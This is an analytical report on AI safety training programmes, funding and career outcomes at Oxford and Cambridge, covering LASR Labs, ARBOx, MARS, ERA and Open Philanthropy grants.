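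When AI Safety Hub wrote up the summer, three of the five teams had papers accepted at workshops and the other two were waiting for a decision. The programme, then called AI Safety Hub Labs, later became LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs). LASR Labs later reported that four of the five teams in 2023 and all five in 2024 had work accepted at a workshop or conference. Most of these were workshop papers, and workshops generally accept more preliminary work than main conferences do, but nine out of ten is still an excellent record for teams with 12 weeks to produce a paper. In 2025 LASR Labs had three papers accepted at the main conference of NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning.

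The Oxford student projects probably led to LASR Labs too, but no one appears to have published a statement confirming it. The evidence is circumstantial. The Oxford group was first called the OxAI Safety Hub, its founders used an AI Safety Hub email address, and the two programmes shared a name and a method.

LASR is now a full-time programme in London, so students can't fit it around their lectures. It is meant for people who hope to join a technical safety team within a year. LASR Labs says former participants have later worked at the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI, but people already that close to a job might well have found one without the programme.

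### Bootcamps in Cambridge and Oxford

Bootcamps teach the engineering that a research project requires. The first ones in both cities used material from MLAB, Redwood Research's machine learning bootcamp. In January 2023 Barnard, Hardie and colleagues ran a nine-day version with CAISH for people who were strong in mathematics but knew little or no machine learning. It was free and attracted 125 applicants for 20 places. Participants stayed at Emmanuel College, and mentors could earn £200 a day.

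CAISH ran a two-week version called CaMLAB from 26 March to 8 April that year. According to Erlebach, participants had to do 12 to 24 hours of preparation before arriving. They spent the first week building basic components in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, including an image-recognition network and the calculation used to adjust a network after a mistake. In the second week they built a small language model, spent two days examining how such models work inside, and finished with two days on reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards). Someone who has built a language model is much better placed to work out what is happening inside one than someone who has only downloaded one ready-made.

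On the January camp's feedback form, 94% of respondents said it had been more valuable than what they would otherwise have done with the time. The published percentages are consistent only with 17 respondents, so this was 16 people out of 17, answering at the end of an exciting camp. An interpretability hackathon that month, organised by Apart Research, which runs such competitions in AI safety, provided more objective evidence that participants had learned something. Teams of participants and teaching assistants took first and second place, although the assistants were experienced programmers and may have done much of the work.

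Oxford had a similar camp for about ten people one autumn, probably in 2023, advertised in *Apply to a small iteration of MLAB to be run in Oxford*. OAISI later set up a regular camp, the Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford (ARBOx). OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx* gives the dates of the first as 6 to 17 January 2025. A January camp falls between New Year and the start of the Oxford term, so students miss no teaching.

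OAISI had run ARBOx three times by spring 2026, when its *Apply for ARBOx4* advertised a fourth round for that summer. Participants have lectures in the morning and program in pairs in the afternoon, with help from teaching assistants. They build GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch. They also learn how developers use human feedback to train models, and repeat one or two published experiments. The camp is free, including accommodation for anyone who lives outside Oxford. Applicants do not have to be Oxford students, though OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* particularly encouraged Oxford students to apply in 2025.

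For 2026, OAISI also planned a stream for people who wanted to run projects, assess grants or explain AI risk to the public. It considered these careers underrated, but dropped the stream before the camp began. OAISI had encouraged strong applicants interested in governance, not just future engineers, to apply for the first ARBOx bootcamp, because it thought some knowledge of machine learning was useful in many safety jobs.

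ARBOx teaches a shortened version of the ARENA syllabus, and OAISI also credits CaMLAB as an inspiration. McDougall and O'Rourke trace ARENA's curriculum to MLAB and to a deep learning course by Jacob Hilton. CaMLAB and ARENA therefore share a source, but there is no good evidence that one led to the other. Several participants in ARENA's 2023 round went on to an ERA fellowship in Cambridge.

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* questions how much these bootcamps teach. The exercises are short and have one right answer, which participants can check with the tests provided, but researchers have to choose the question and decide whether to believe the result. The proposal suggests that the main benefit of attending is the signal it sends to other programmes. Many participants have done safety research before they arrive, and at least four people from ARBOx have gone on to highly selective fellowships.

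An ARBOx organiser replied that this was at best an incomplete explanation, because a quick look at the survey data suggested that participants with more research experience had found the camp no less useful for their technical skills. That is some evidence of learning, though it relies on participants' own judgement. The four fellowships are consistent with either explanation. OAISI has many more qualified applicants than places, so the people it picks would probably do well in other competitions anyway.

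Whether ARBOx makes students better engineers or only improves their CVs matters more for the field than for the students. If it only improves CVs, it changes which good applicant gets a fellowship without giving the field a better engineer. OAISI names Anthropic and Redwood Research among its alumni's employers but doesn't give the total number of alumni, so the proportion with such jobs is unknown.

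### MARS

CAISH's MARS programme, originally short for Mentorship for Alignment Research Students, gives students a project and a supervisor while they continue their degrees. The first round must have begun by autumn 2024, because CAISH was then recruiting for the second and could already mention a paper by earlier participants at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

The second round ran from January to April 2025. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 2.0* describes a two-stage selection process. Applicants first filled in a general form, and some also did a coding test or a written assignment. Mentors then considered promising applicants for their projects, and could ask for an interview or more work. This protects mentors from spending three months with someone who cannot do the job, but it can be hard on applicants. In the fourth round, which began in December 2025, Cambridge AI Safety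 Hub's *MARS 4.0 Participant Application* warned that applying to a single mentor could take up to two hours.

Each round starts with a week in person, when the teams plan their projects and begin work. Participants then continue remotely for two or three months, usually for 8 to 15 hours a week. They meet their supervisor weekly, and a research manager helps keep the project moving. MARS doesn't pay them, but it covers accommodation and at least some travel for the first week. Mentors and participants have mostly liked the in-person week, which seems to give projects momentum.

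In the summer of 2025, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub offered mentors $30 an hour for about ten hours in the opening week and a weekly meeting after that. If the meetings lasted an hour, a mentor would have spent about 21 hours on a project by late September and earned about $630. Each participant would have worked 90 to 165 hours, not counting the first week. The supervision was cheap, partly because many mentors could presumably earn far more than $30 an hour elsewhere.

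The fifth round, MARS V, offered more than 20 projects in 2026. Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *MARS V* (2026) lists a computing budget of at least $2,000 for each team, which would come to more than $40,000 across the programme. One project, led by James Lucassen of Redwood Research, explored letting a capable but untrusted AI system do most of a job while a weaker, trusted system handles certain steps. The team would build this setup and work out how to evaluate it. A student who has only read about AI control would learn a lot from trying to make this work.

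Participants in earlier rounds have published at NeurIPS, EMNLP, the machine learning conference ICML, and ControlConf, a meeting on AI control. CAISH has not said how many papers they published or how many teams finished without one. MARS may well have a lower success rate than LASR, whose participants work full-time and have no exams to revise for, but outsiders cannot check this without those figures.

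### ERA and the path of one project

ERA's summer fellowship takes more time and pays its participants. Nandini Shiralkar founded it in 2021 while studying engineering at Cambridge, when it was part of the student-run initiative CERI. According to ERA, it had supported just over 60 fellows by the end of its third summer.

In 2023 the fellowship lasted eight weeks and was open to anyone who wanted to become a researcher, including undergraduates. ERA received more than 600 applications that year. Its first three summers had only about a tenth that many fellows in total, so the 2023 acceptance rate must have been well below 10%.

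ERA fellows in 2023 proposed their own topics, whereas MARS participants join projects that a mentor has already planned. ERA wanted to develop people who could set a research agenda as well as follow one. A beginner may choose a question that is too large for one summer or that nobody needs answered. To reduce this risk, a research manager helped each fellow turn the topic into a proposal, and the fellow then planned the project in detail with a mentor who knew the subject. ERA was still only moderately confident that the projects suited the fellows, because it depended on the mentors to steer them.

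Claire Dennis, one of the fellows that summer, had just finished a master's in public affairs at Princeton, focusing on climate change and AI policy. Dennis had also been a policy fellow at the Responsible AI Institute. Dennis's ERA project was about what role the United Nations could play in governing AI. It led to a report, *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, which Dennis wrote with people from the Simon Institute and UN University. For someone who wants to work in policy, a report written with people close to the UN may be more useful than a paper at an academic conference.

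Dennis then co-authored a paper on international frameworks for AI and became a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* adds that Dennis now works on AI governance at Microsoft and considers the fellowship a turning point. There is no reason to doubt this, but Dennis was already interested in AI policy and had good credentials. The summer of 2023 was an unusually good time to enter the field because governments were rushing to respond to ChatGPT. ERA gave Dennis time, colleagues and a subject at the right moment, and it is hard to say which of these mattered most.

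The other fellows ERA quotes mostly describe a similar effect. In 12 testimonials, one fellow says they would very probably not have their current job without the fellowship, and three others say it sped up their development or their path into the field. A 2025 fellow credits ERA with a big influence on *Deep Ignorance*, a project on removing dangerous biological information from an AI model's training data. In that case ERA benefited existing research, which its advice helped to get in front of leading AI companies.

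ERA names 27 alumni who work on reducing the risks from advanced AI, three of them at the UK AI Security Institute. That is at most 14% of the more than 200 fellows ERA has supported, but ERA chose these people as examples, so the share of fellows doing this work could be far higher. The list is also a little out of date, since Dennis still appears in it as working at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

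An older estimate is much more favourable. In 2023 ERA thought that about 80% of its earlier fellows were still doing work relevant to existential risk, and that about 60% were doing research. It based this on personal contact and "rough googling", and had low confidence that the fellows, most of whom were still students, would stay in the field. The estimate also covered fellows working on other risks, so it doesn't show how many entered AI safety.

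| Programme | Time required | Pay for participants | What is known about results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Hub Labs, 2023 | 12 weeks, part- or full-time | None | 4 of 5 teams had papers accepted |
| ARBOx | 2 weeks, full-time | None, but free accommodation | Some employers named, no total |
| MARS V, 2026 | 1 week in person, then 8–10 weeks part-time | None, but travel and accommodation covered | Conferences named for earlier rounds, no total |
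| ERA fellowship, 2023 | 8 weeks | Paid | 27 alumni named out of more than 200 from all years |

Fellows in 2023 rated how much they had learned at 8.4 out of 10 on average, but ERA concluded that it should teach more about research methods. It has since built up a large staff to support its fellows, and now has seven research managers for its AI fellowship, six for a programme on AI security and three for one on AI and biology. The AI fellowship had 24 fellows in the summer of 2026, so each of its managers would have had three or four.

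At least two of those managers, Jacob Davies and Jake Charnock, are former ERA fellows. A programme that trains its own supervisors can grow without taking more time from the field's most senior people. But it also means that some of ERA's successful alumni are working for ERA, and these programmes will only produce more research if enough of the people they train eventually do research themselves.

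### Fewer of the participants are local

In early 2025, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) designed MARS mainly for people living in the UK, especially around Cambridge, Oxford and London, and offered participants £100 for travel. By 2026 it was also recruiting in the United States. CAISH's *Summer research fellowship for computer science students* (2026) invited applications from the University of Florida, and CAISH's *Invitation to apply for the Mentorship for Alignment Researchers* (2026) told students at Purdue University in Indiana that the programme would cover their airfare and visa costs. CAISH had also changed the last word of the programme's name from "Students" to "Researchers", and wanted working professionals as well.

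CAISH still wanted to attract students from nearby. Its notice to Oxford mathematicians stressed that the in-person week would be in Oxford, despite the organisation's name (Cambridge AI Safety Hub, 2026), but students at Purdue heard that it would be in Cambridge. The programme had two possible starting weeks in July, so perhaps each city hosted one. Without figures for where the participants studied, we cannot assume that British students produced any of MARS V's projects or papers.

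ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* gives short biographies of all 24 fellows. Only four were clearly students at British universities at the time (two at Cambridge, one at Oxford and one at Warwick). A fifth had just finished a master's degree at Cambridge. The others included a lawyer from India, a former adviser to the office of Spain's prime minister and someone who had spent ten years at Google.

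At least nine of the 24 had already taken part in another AI safety programme or done related research. Jazon Szabo had completed fellowships at LASR Labs and at MATS, a well-known mentoring programme for alignment researchers. Zach Liu, a Cambridge engineering student from Singapore, had run CAISH's student committee and taken part in MARS and ARENA before joining ERA. If Liu goes on to a safety job, CAISH, ARENA and ERA could each count the same person as an alumnus in the field, as with Anna, the invented student.

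This also happens with people who never studied in Britain. Richard Ren attended the January 2023 bootcamp as an undergraduate at the University of Pennsylvania and judged it at least three to five times as productive as studying the material alone. ERA's alumni list now shows Ren working at the Center for AI Safety in the United States.

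## Paid organisers, offices and grants

CAISH had a full-time organiser to run its first-year programme, which was more than most students could have managed alongside a degree. Effective altruist funders had started paying people to run local groups on a larger scale only in 2018. The money came first from the Centre for Effective Altruism and later mostly from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving (editor's note, *Technology Policy Fellowship*).

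### The Centre's Community Building Grants

The Centre for Effective Altruism offered individuals and groups between $5,000 and $100,000, mainly so that groups run by volunteers could move to full-time staff. *Announcing Effective Altruism Community Building Grants* (2018) gives the default for a full-time organiser as $35,000 to live on for a year, plus $10,000 for the group's expenses. Organisers had to send a short report with itemised spending every quarter and a full report at the end. The Centre wanted people with a thorough knowledge of effective altruism, and considered whether it would be excited to have ten or a hundred more like them.

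The Centre had considered such grants before and decided against them, partly because good organisers tend to have other good options, and running a group might not be the best use of their time. It also worried that once a city had a stable group, nobody would try to start a better one. By 2018 the Centre thought the movement had more money than before but still lacked talented people, and that local groups might be a way to use the money to gain more of them. The worry that an established group would deter new ones proved exaggerated in Oxford and Cambridge, at least for AI safety, since students and graduates started separate safety groups in both cities in 2022.

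The first round produced 22 offers worth $623,000. In the first year, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2018) planned to judge a group mainly by how many members reached an interview for internships or graduate programmes in priority areas. After that, it would count how many went on to work in those areas. An organiser who wanted another year's pay therefore had a reason to steer members toward particular jobs. The Centre recognised that organisers might push people into applications that didn't suit them, or stop questioning whether career changes were the right thing to work on. It hoped to reduce these risks by giving credit for other achievements case by case.

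The Centre imagined that within a few years the equivalent of 50 full-time organisers might help more than 100 members a year into high-priority positions across all causes. That is only about two members a year per organiser, so the scheme's value depended heavily on whether those members would have found such work anyway.

In October 2019, the Centre for Effective Altruism renewed its grants to groups including EA Oxford and EA Cambridge. Its *EA Community Building Grants* (2019) lists the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff for Oxford and 1.5 for Cambridge, each for a year, but does not give the amounts. At the previous year's default rate, living costs for the staff of both groups would have come to about $108,500. The Centre also paid one person to run the Student Career Planning Project, which had spun out of EA Oxford.

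When the Centre for Effective Altruism narrowed the programme in 2021, it kept both universities on a list of 17 priority universities, chosen mainly for their record of producing very influential graduates, such as Nobel prize winners and politicians. The Centre had found a strong organiser for Cambridge through an open hiring round in 2020, but such rounds took a lot of staff time.

### Open Philanthropy's organiser fellowship

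In 2022 Open Philanthropy launched the University Organiser Fellowship, which paid students as well as graduates to run groups at almost any university in the world. The groups could focus on effective altruism, AI safety, existential risk, rationality or forecasting. CAISH could therefore tell applicants for its top job to apply to the fellowship for their pay.

By August 2022 the foundation had offered money to 47 of the 78 organisers it had evaluated. Asya Bergal, who helped run the scheme, looked above all for people who were open-minded, understood their subject and cared about the group. Bergal thought an ambitious organiser with a weak grasp of the ideas could do more harm than an unambitious one, by misrepresenting them to more people. Bergal also thought groups would generally do better if they had a small core and good discussions than if they spent most of their effort on recruitment.

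The pay was good for a first job. Open Philanthropy at first offered British organisers who were no longer undergraduates £35,800 to £55,900 a year for full-time work. It later set the starting range at £48,000 to £60,000, with up to 25% more for work that needed technical expertise. Undergraduates working part-time typically got £15 to £19 an hour. Most grants went to people who worked 15 hours a week or less. Fellows could spend a tenth of their paid time learning about their group's subject. Groups could also apply for expenses, commonly between $2,000 and $40,000 a year.

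Bergal's colleague Claire Zabel defended these rates, arguing that groups varied a lot, even at the top universities, and that better organisers probably explained some of the difference. She was fairly confident that raising an organiser's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worth the money if it made a group five percentage points more likely to be very strong instead of average. For someone who works 15 hours a week for 30 weeks, the rise costs $6,750, so the foundation would in effect pay $135,000 for each average group that became a very strong one.

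Zabel also worried that generous pay would attract people who did not share the foundation's aims, which would be hard to notice because a group's results are hard to measure. Generous pay could also look frivolous, though perhaps less so in an AI safety group, since people expect AI jobs to pay well. Another weakness was that the foundation gave organisers money but no mentoring or retreats, and had to refer them elsewhere for help.

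Open Philanthropy recommended about $5.9 million for its fellows between 2022 and April 2024. Oxford and Cambridge are on its list of more than 100 universities and cities, but the foundation does not say how much of the total their organisers received.

The scheme closed on 22 July 2025. Coefficient Giving's *University Group Funding* refers effective altruism groups to the Centre and AI safety groups to Kairos, a smaller organisation. According to Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, safety organisers will receive money and mentoring, which would fix one of the old scheme's main faults.

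Effective altruism groups got worse funding terms. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Group Support Grants* lists a default of $400 to $1,500 a year, which groups cannot use to pay for anyone's time. They can spend it on an AI safety fellowship, though a group devoted to AI safety should look elsewhere for funding. Community Building Grants still exist, but EA Forum's *EA Community Building Grants* describes them as support for professional city and national groups. A student who wants to be a paid organiser now has a clearer route through AI safety than through effective altruism.

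### What a shared office adds

Cambridge students have plenty of libraries to work in, so the Meridian Office's main advantage is that researchers work there too. A student who is stuck on an experiment might find someone at the next table who has had the same problem, or hear about a project that needs another programmer. CAISH's staff also run a programme for visiting researchers and organise lab meetings and journal clubs, where newcomers can see how researchers criticise one another's work (Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2025)).

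Meals help for the same reason. EA Cambridge has held short talks with dinner, and CAISH has fed the facilitators of its policy course. Eating together gives people a reason to stay and talk, and a first-year may find it easier to ask a researcher a question over dinner than by email. But nobody has published figures on how many students found a supervisor or a job through the office.

Open Philanthropy's *Meridian — Operating Costs* lists a grant of £717,807 over three years, or about £239,000 a year, for Meridian's office, staff, events and programmes. The closest Oxford equivalent is a pair of grants listed by Good Ventures, totalling £23,575, to cover OAISI's access fees for a shared office. OAISI does not seem to run an office of its own. Longterm Wiki's *Oxford AI Safety Initiative — Office Access* dates both grants to January 2025.

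Oxford also had much larger offices for professionals. Open Philanthropy gave £1.5 million for a space shared by the Future of Humanity Institute (a research centre on existential risk) and several related organisations. It gave a further $500,000 for an office in the city (*Effective Ventures Foundation Office Space 2024*). Some students may have visited, but neither grant was for a student group, and it is not known whether OAISI paid for access to either space.

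### The money that can be traced

The largest grants went to ERA, which pays its fellows. Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance — Cambridge Fellowship (2023)* records £661,720 for that year's programme. ERA had supported just over 60 fellows by the end of its third summer, in 2023, so the grant came to at least about £11,000 per fellow that year, or about £33,000 if a third of them attended in 2023. BlueDot Impact spent roughly £440 per student on its 2022 course. Paid research is bound to cost more than a reading course, so the difference isn't evidence of waste, but a fellowship has to change far more careers per participant to be as good a use of money.

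Later revisions make the size of some grants uncertain. Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance* lists £809,000, or $1,015,101, for ERA in January 2024. Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risk Alliance Cambridge AI Fellowship* lists the same sum in pounds but only $832,814, so the foundation may have reduced the grant later. The text of Good Ventures' *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative — Student Group Expenses* gives £24,551 (about $31,000), but the total is now $50,006. ERA's funding then rose to £1,876,458 in Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025*.

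| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably March 2022 | CERI | $509,543 | Summer research programme | Open Philanthropy |
| Probably autumn 2022, from the exchange rate | Catherine Brewer, for the OxAI Safety Hub | £10,540 | Building an AI safety community in Oxford | Open Philanthropy |
| Unknown | Cambridge Effective Altruism | £21,200 | Cambridge AI Safety Labs, supervised student research | Open Philanthropy |
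| January 2023 | ERA | £661,720 | Summer fellowship | Open Philanthropy |
| December 2023 | CERI | £24,551, later increased | Student group expenses | Good Ventures |
| January 2024 | ERA | £809,000, possibly reduced later | Summer fellowship on AI | Good Ventures |
| Unknown | CAISH | £164,884 | Salaries, events, programmes and retreats | Open Philanthropy |
| September 2024 | Meridian | £717,807 over three years | Office, salaries, events and programmes | Open Philanthropy |
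| January 2025 | OAISI | £23,575 in two grants | Access to a shared office | Good Ventures |
| 2025 | ERA | £1,876,458 | Two fellowships and a conference | Open Philanthropy |

The figures in the table do not add up to the total cost of the groups, because they leave out the organisers' individual fellowships and the Centre's grants to EA Oxford and EA Cambridge. Some of the money may also overlap, since Meridian employs CAISH's staff and both organisations received grants for salaries and events.

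Including the Centre's grants would also count some money twice, because some of the Centre's funding came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support and Community-Building Grants (2019)* lists $1,755,921, awarded a month before the Centre announced its renewals for Oxford and Cambridge. Open Philanthropy also gave $4,929,000 to the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund to pass on to other projects, so including that fund's grants would cause the same problem.

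### Losing the person who runs it

Turnover was the groups' main weakness. Erlebach stepped down from CAISH in the summer of 2023, after about a year, and advertised for a person or team to take over in September. Applicants had until 21 July to ask Open Philanthropy for funding and could expect a decision in early August. CAISH had premises, members and a year's experience, but about two months before the new academic year it had no successor in place.

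CAISH survived, though its leadership was still new in early 2025, when Harrison had been working there full-time for about six months (Harrison, 2025). Harrison was looking for a new colleague, who would earn roughly £45,000 to £56,000 a year, but the initial contract ran only from March to June. CAISH thought there was a strong chance of extending it by a year. Four guaranteed months is still not much to offer someone who might have to give up another job or move to Britain.

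CAISH now depends less on one person. Meridian handles some of the administration, so programmes can continue more easily when a director leaves. In the summer of 2025 CAISH was also recruiting a manager to help run MARS and design courses, which Erlebach once had to do alongside everything else. But CAISH still needs grants. Its own £164,884 would pay about three salaries for a year at Harrison's rates, leaving little for events, and Meridian's three-year grant will presumably run out around September 2027.

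Oxford's safety group had a different problem when students ran it, which was finding organisers. It had set out to attract technical students who wanted to do research, and it succeeded. When the organiser who ran it for a year needed a successor, most of the members were very clever but not very organised, and they thought research was cooler and more prestigious than running a group. The organiser had taken the job because nobody else seemed willing, despite being busy and not feeling well suited to it. The handover went very well, which the organiser put down to luck.

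The organiser could easily delegate projects that excited people, and thought the group's biggest successes came from members who each took on one thing they loved. But nobody wanted to put up posters, prepare rooms or write to the university, and it was awkward to give such jobs to fellow students, so the organiser usually did them. The organiser advised starting the search for a successor early.

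A research-minded group will probably always struggle to find organisers, because the better it is at getting members into research, the fewer of them will want to spend a year on tasks such as booking rooms. A paid administrator could take over those tasks, and an open hiring round can find an organiser outside the membership. Neither fully solves the problem, since someone hired from outside may know few students and can also leave after a year.

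### Organising as a first job

The groups can attract better candidates if running one helps the organiser's career, and an organiser who had worked at EA Oxford for a few months argued that it often does. Organisers have to understand the arguments properly to lead discussions, and they learn to manage people, plan events and speak in public, whereas many entry-level jobs are much narrower. They also meet more senior people who may later hire or fund them. Former organisers have gone into operations, policy, research and jobs at organisations such as the Centre.

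Harrison made a similar case and added that organisers can influence the field more than many individual researchers do, for instance by choosing which researchers become mentors. In a programme like MARS, that choice largely determines what participants work on. But Harrison was writing a job advert, and the Oxford organiser admitted that the argument might be a way of justifying a decision already made.

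Organisers usually have no manager, and the Oxford organiser knew several people who had burned out or left early. A group's reputation can also affect the reputations of the people who run it. One reader, a former researcher who had gone on to run a talent-search organisation, suspected that most people would learn faster in a specialised job at an established organisation with better mentoring. This reader had learned far less in the past year or two than as a researcher, but had never run a university group and was partly guessing.

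The objection is strongest for future technical researchers. A year of running events will not teach them to design experiments, and a place at ERA or a job as a research engineer would be better preparation. They could still help on a student committee, as Zach Liu did at CAISH before becoming an ERA fellow. For someone who wants to run programmes for a living, a student group is one of the few places where a recent graduate can be in charge of one. Huw Thomas went from leading EA Oxford to advising university groups across the movement.

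Running a group may be good for the organiser but still a loss for AI safety, if a promising researcher gives up a year of research to do it. The Centre once hoped that an organiser would help two members a year into the field. If one of those two would not have entered otherwise and stays for five years, the field gains far more than it loses. If both would have entered just as soon without the organiser, the field has lost a year of research.

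## How many British students entered AI safety work

Neither the groups nor their funders appear to have published a count of the Oxford or Cambridge students who entered AI safety work. CAISH names some of its past members' employers but gives no numbers. In 2023 ERA described what some of its alumni were doing, but said this was not meant as proof of its impact and that it might publish a separate evaluation. It does not seem to have published one.

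Student groups can count how many of their members enter AI safety work. In *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, Khire, yix and colleagues report that their group placed at least 15 members in AI safety roles in one academic year, though they call that year an outlier. For Oxford and Cambridge, public biographies can establish a minimum, and surveys and alumni records give some idea of how much higher the real number is.

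### Careers that can be named

At least five people belonged to one of the groups, had studied at a British university and later held a safety job.

| Person | Group | Safety work | Counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Cambridge's effective altruism group | Anthropic, then Google DeepMind | Yes |
| Catherine Brewer | Oxford's effective altruism group | AI governance at Coefficient Giving | Yes |
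| Edward Kembery | CAISH | Centre for the Governance of AI | Yes |
| Nick Marsh | OAISI | AI Futures Project | Yes |
| Alejandro Ortega | EA Oxford | Apollo Research | Yes, but a Bristol graduate |
| Rohan Selva-Radov | OAISI | Macroscopic Ventures | No, unclear which came first |
| James Lester | EA Cambridge, then OAISI | ERA fellowship | No, no later safety job listed |
| Jamie Bernardi | Cambridge's AI safety discussion group | BlueDot Impact | No, possibly a researcher already |
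| Arjun Khandelwal | OAISI | METR, before Oxford | No |

Nanda gives the fullest account of what drew him in. Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving published it in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, along with accounts from several other people she considers successful. At 14, Nanda read a long work of Harry Potter fan fiction that led him to effective altruism. At Cambridge he made friends in the effective altruism group and began to think he should act on these ideas in his career, but he still expected to go into finance and found AI safety "kind of weird and vague".

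In his second year, a call with 80,000 Hours convinced him that he was being too perfectionist about the decision. It also put him in touch with researchers, some of whom he already knew but had never approached. After graduating in 2020, he nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. Instead he spent a year on three safety internships, one at DeepMind, and then Anthropic offered him a job.

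Brewer had also found effective altruism before university, by searching online for careers advice. At Oxford, Brewer made friends in the group who cared about AI safety and became interested in it by arguing with them. Someone in the group recommended the Cambridge summer fellowship that later became ERA. Brewer found a later fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI even more helpful, and then took a job at Open Philanthropy. Nanda and Brewer had both already heard of effective altruism, and they describe their student groups as giving them friends who took the ideas seriously.

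The other three have not explained in their public biographies what drew them to AI safety. Kembery took a master's in AI ethics at Cambridge and helped set up CAISH's policy side, according to ERA's *Our Fellows*. According to OAISI's *Current members*, Marsh co-founded OAISI and took leave from an Oxford degree to work for the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. Ortega led EA Oxford before joining Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, but had studied at Bristol and may have graduated by then. Without Ortega, the minimum is four.

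All three had founded or led part of a group. Such people are easy to find because organising is more worth mentioning in a professional biography than attending a discussion course five years ago. They are also the members least likely to have needed persuading.

Whether to count the doubtful cases depends on small details. Khandelwal had helped METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, before coming to Oxford. In *Jamie Bernardi since St John's*, Bernardi recalls leaving a job at the company Audio Analytic with a grant to work full-time on an algorithm that asks a human for help when its actions might cause harm. He met his BlueDot co-founders later, so they did not bring him into the field, though earlier contact with Cambridge's effective altruists might have. Selva-Radov worked on AI safety investments while president of OAISI. Lester's ERA fellowship does not count on its own.

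Counting ERA as one of the groups would add three possible names, none of them certain. ERA lists Jai Patel and Tom Reed at the UK AI Security Institute and Duncan McClements at *Inference Magazine*, and all three had studied at Cambridge. But Patel was already working with the institute when ERA published the fellows' biographies, and ERA already described Reed as a researcher in technical governance. Whether McClements now does safety work depends on what the magazine job involves.

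The minimum of five also excludes anyone whose only safety job was running one of the groups, even though those who first joined as students count as entrants. It is therefore useful mainly as proof that the route exists.

### What people in the field told their funder

Open Philanthropy has twice surveyed people about how they came to their work. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes the first survey, which ran from September to November 2020. Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied. This response rate of about 90% is high for a form that took around three hours, even with a $200 payment.

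The high response rate does not make the sample representative, because only people known to Open Philanthropy or its advisers were invited. The advisers recommended people who worked on, or were interested in, problems affecting the long-term future, and whose careers they expected to be especially valuable. According to Rose, a rough test was whether an adviser would rather see their second-favourite organisation lose a $150,000 donation than see the person barred from the field. Some respondents worked on biosecurity or on building the effective altruism movement, and others were still deciding.

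About 8% of respondents had been undergraduates at Oxford and another 8% at Cambridge, according to Rose. That is about 35 people. Some of them may never have joined a student group, and the survey mostly covered influences from 2015 to 2018, before either city had a separate AI safety group.

Open Philanthropy gave each group points according to how much respondents said it had helped them. Rose reports that the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard together received 44% of the points for groups of any kind. Their share was 53% when Open Philanthropy gave more weight to respondents whose careers it considered more valuable. These percentages measure reported help, not numbers of people, and they combine the two British universities with two American ones. All four groups were among the older ones, so they had had more time to influence people, and a fair number of respondents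 had founded or run the group they credited.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy asked 329 people to name the four biggest influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. University groups received the most mentions, 82, compared with 66 for 80,000 Hours. Bergal warns that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do this kind of recruiting, and that a survey from a funder may have led people to think of its grantees. She does not give a response rate or say which universities the 82 mentions referred to.

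A rough estimate is still possible. In 2020 the four leading universities received just under 70% of the points for university groups, and the same share of the 82 would be about 57 people. If Oxford and Cambridge accounted for half of those, about 28 people in the sample would have counted one of their groups among their main influences. The figure would be 14 if they accounted for a quarter and 43 if they accounted for three quarters. Many new groups had started by 2023, so the four universities' share had probably fallen, which would make these estimates too high. But the survey reached only part of the field, so the number across the whole field could be higher.

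Only five of the 329 named the online AGI Safety Fundamentals course, even though BlueDot Impact counts 105 entrants from the 2022 round alone. The survey may have missed most of those people, but it is also likely that many took the course as one step among several and would mainly credit something else.

### An illustration from the 2022 course

BlueDot Impact has not said how many of the 342 people it accepted in 2022 were at Oxford or Cambridge. Suppose 5% to 20% were, and that they entered the field at the same rate as everyone else.

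| Assumed share at Oxford or Cambridge | Participants | Entrants | Counterfactual entrants, by BlueDot's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 | 5 | 1 |
| 10% | 34 | 10–11 | 2 |
| 20% | 68 | 21 | 4 |

The shares are assumptions, and the lower half of the range seems more likely. Most participants in 2021 lived outside the UK. In early 2022 groups at both universities ran the course locally, so students there had less need of the online version. The average rate is also too high for students, because an undergraduate who took the course in their first or second year would still have been at university for most of the two years before BlueDot checked who had a job.

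Doubling the shares gives about 10 to 42 entrants from all British universities. The upper figure assumes that 40% of participants were students in Britain, which would be surprising because many participants were abroad and many already had jobs.

The last column is the weakest because it depends on BlueDot's own assessment of 20 people. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* audited 17 programmes, including BlueDot, MARS and ERA, and found none that had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group.

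### People counted twice, and people nobody counts

The best evidence on overlap between programmes is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, an undated analysis of 647 profiles of current and former fellows. Clay looked at nine fellowships that might lead directly to a job, including ERA, MATS and the fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Adding up complete alumni lists from every fellowship would therefore count the 647 at least 786 times, making the total more than a fifth too high. The overlap is greater for ERA, where 25 of the 84 alumni in the dataset had done another fellowship, and 17 of those had done one after ERA. Clay found 13 direct moves between ERA and the Centre for the Governance of AI, counting both directions, and no other pair of programmes had more.

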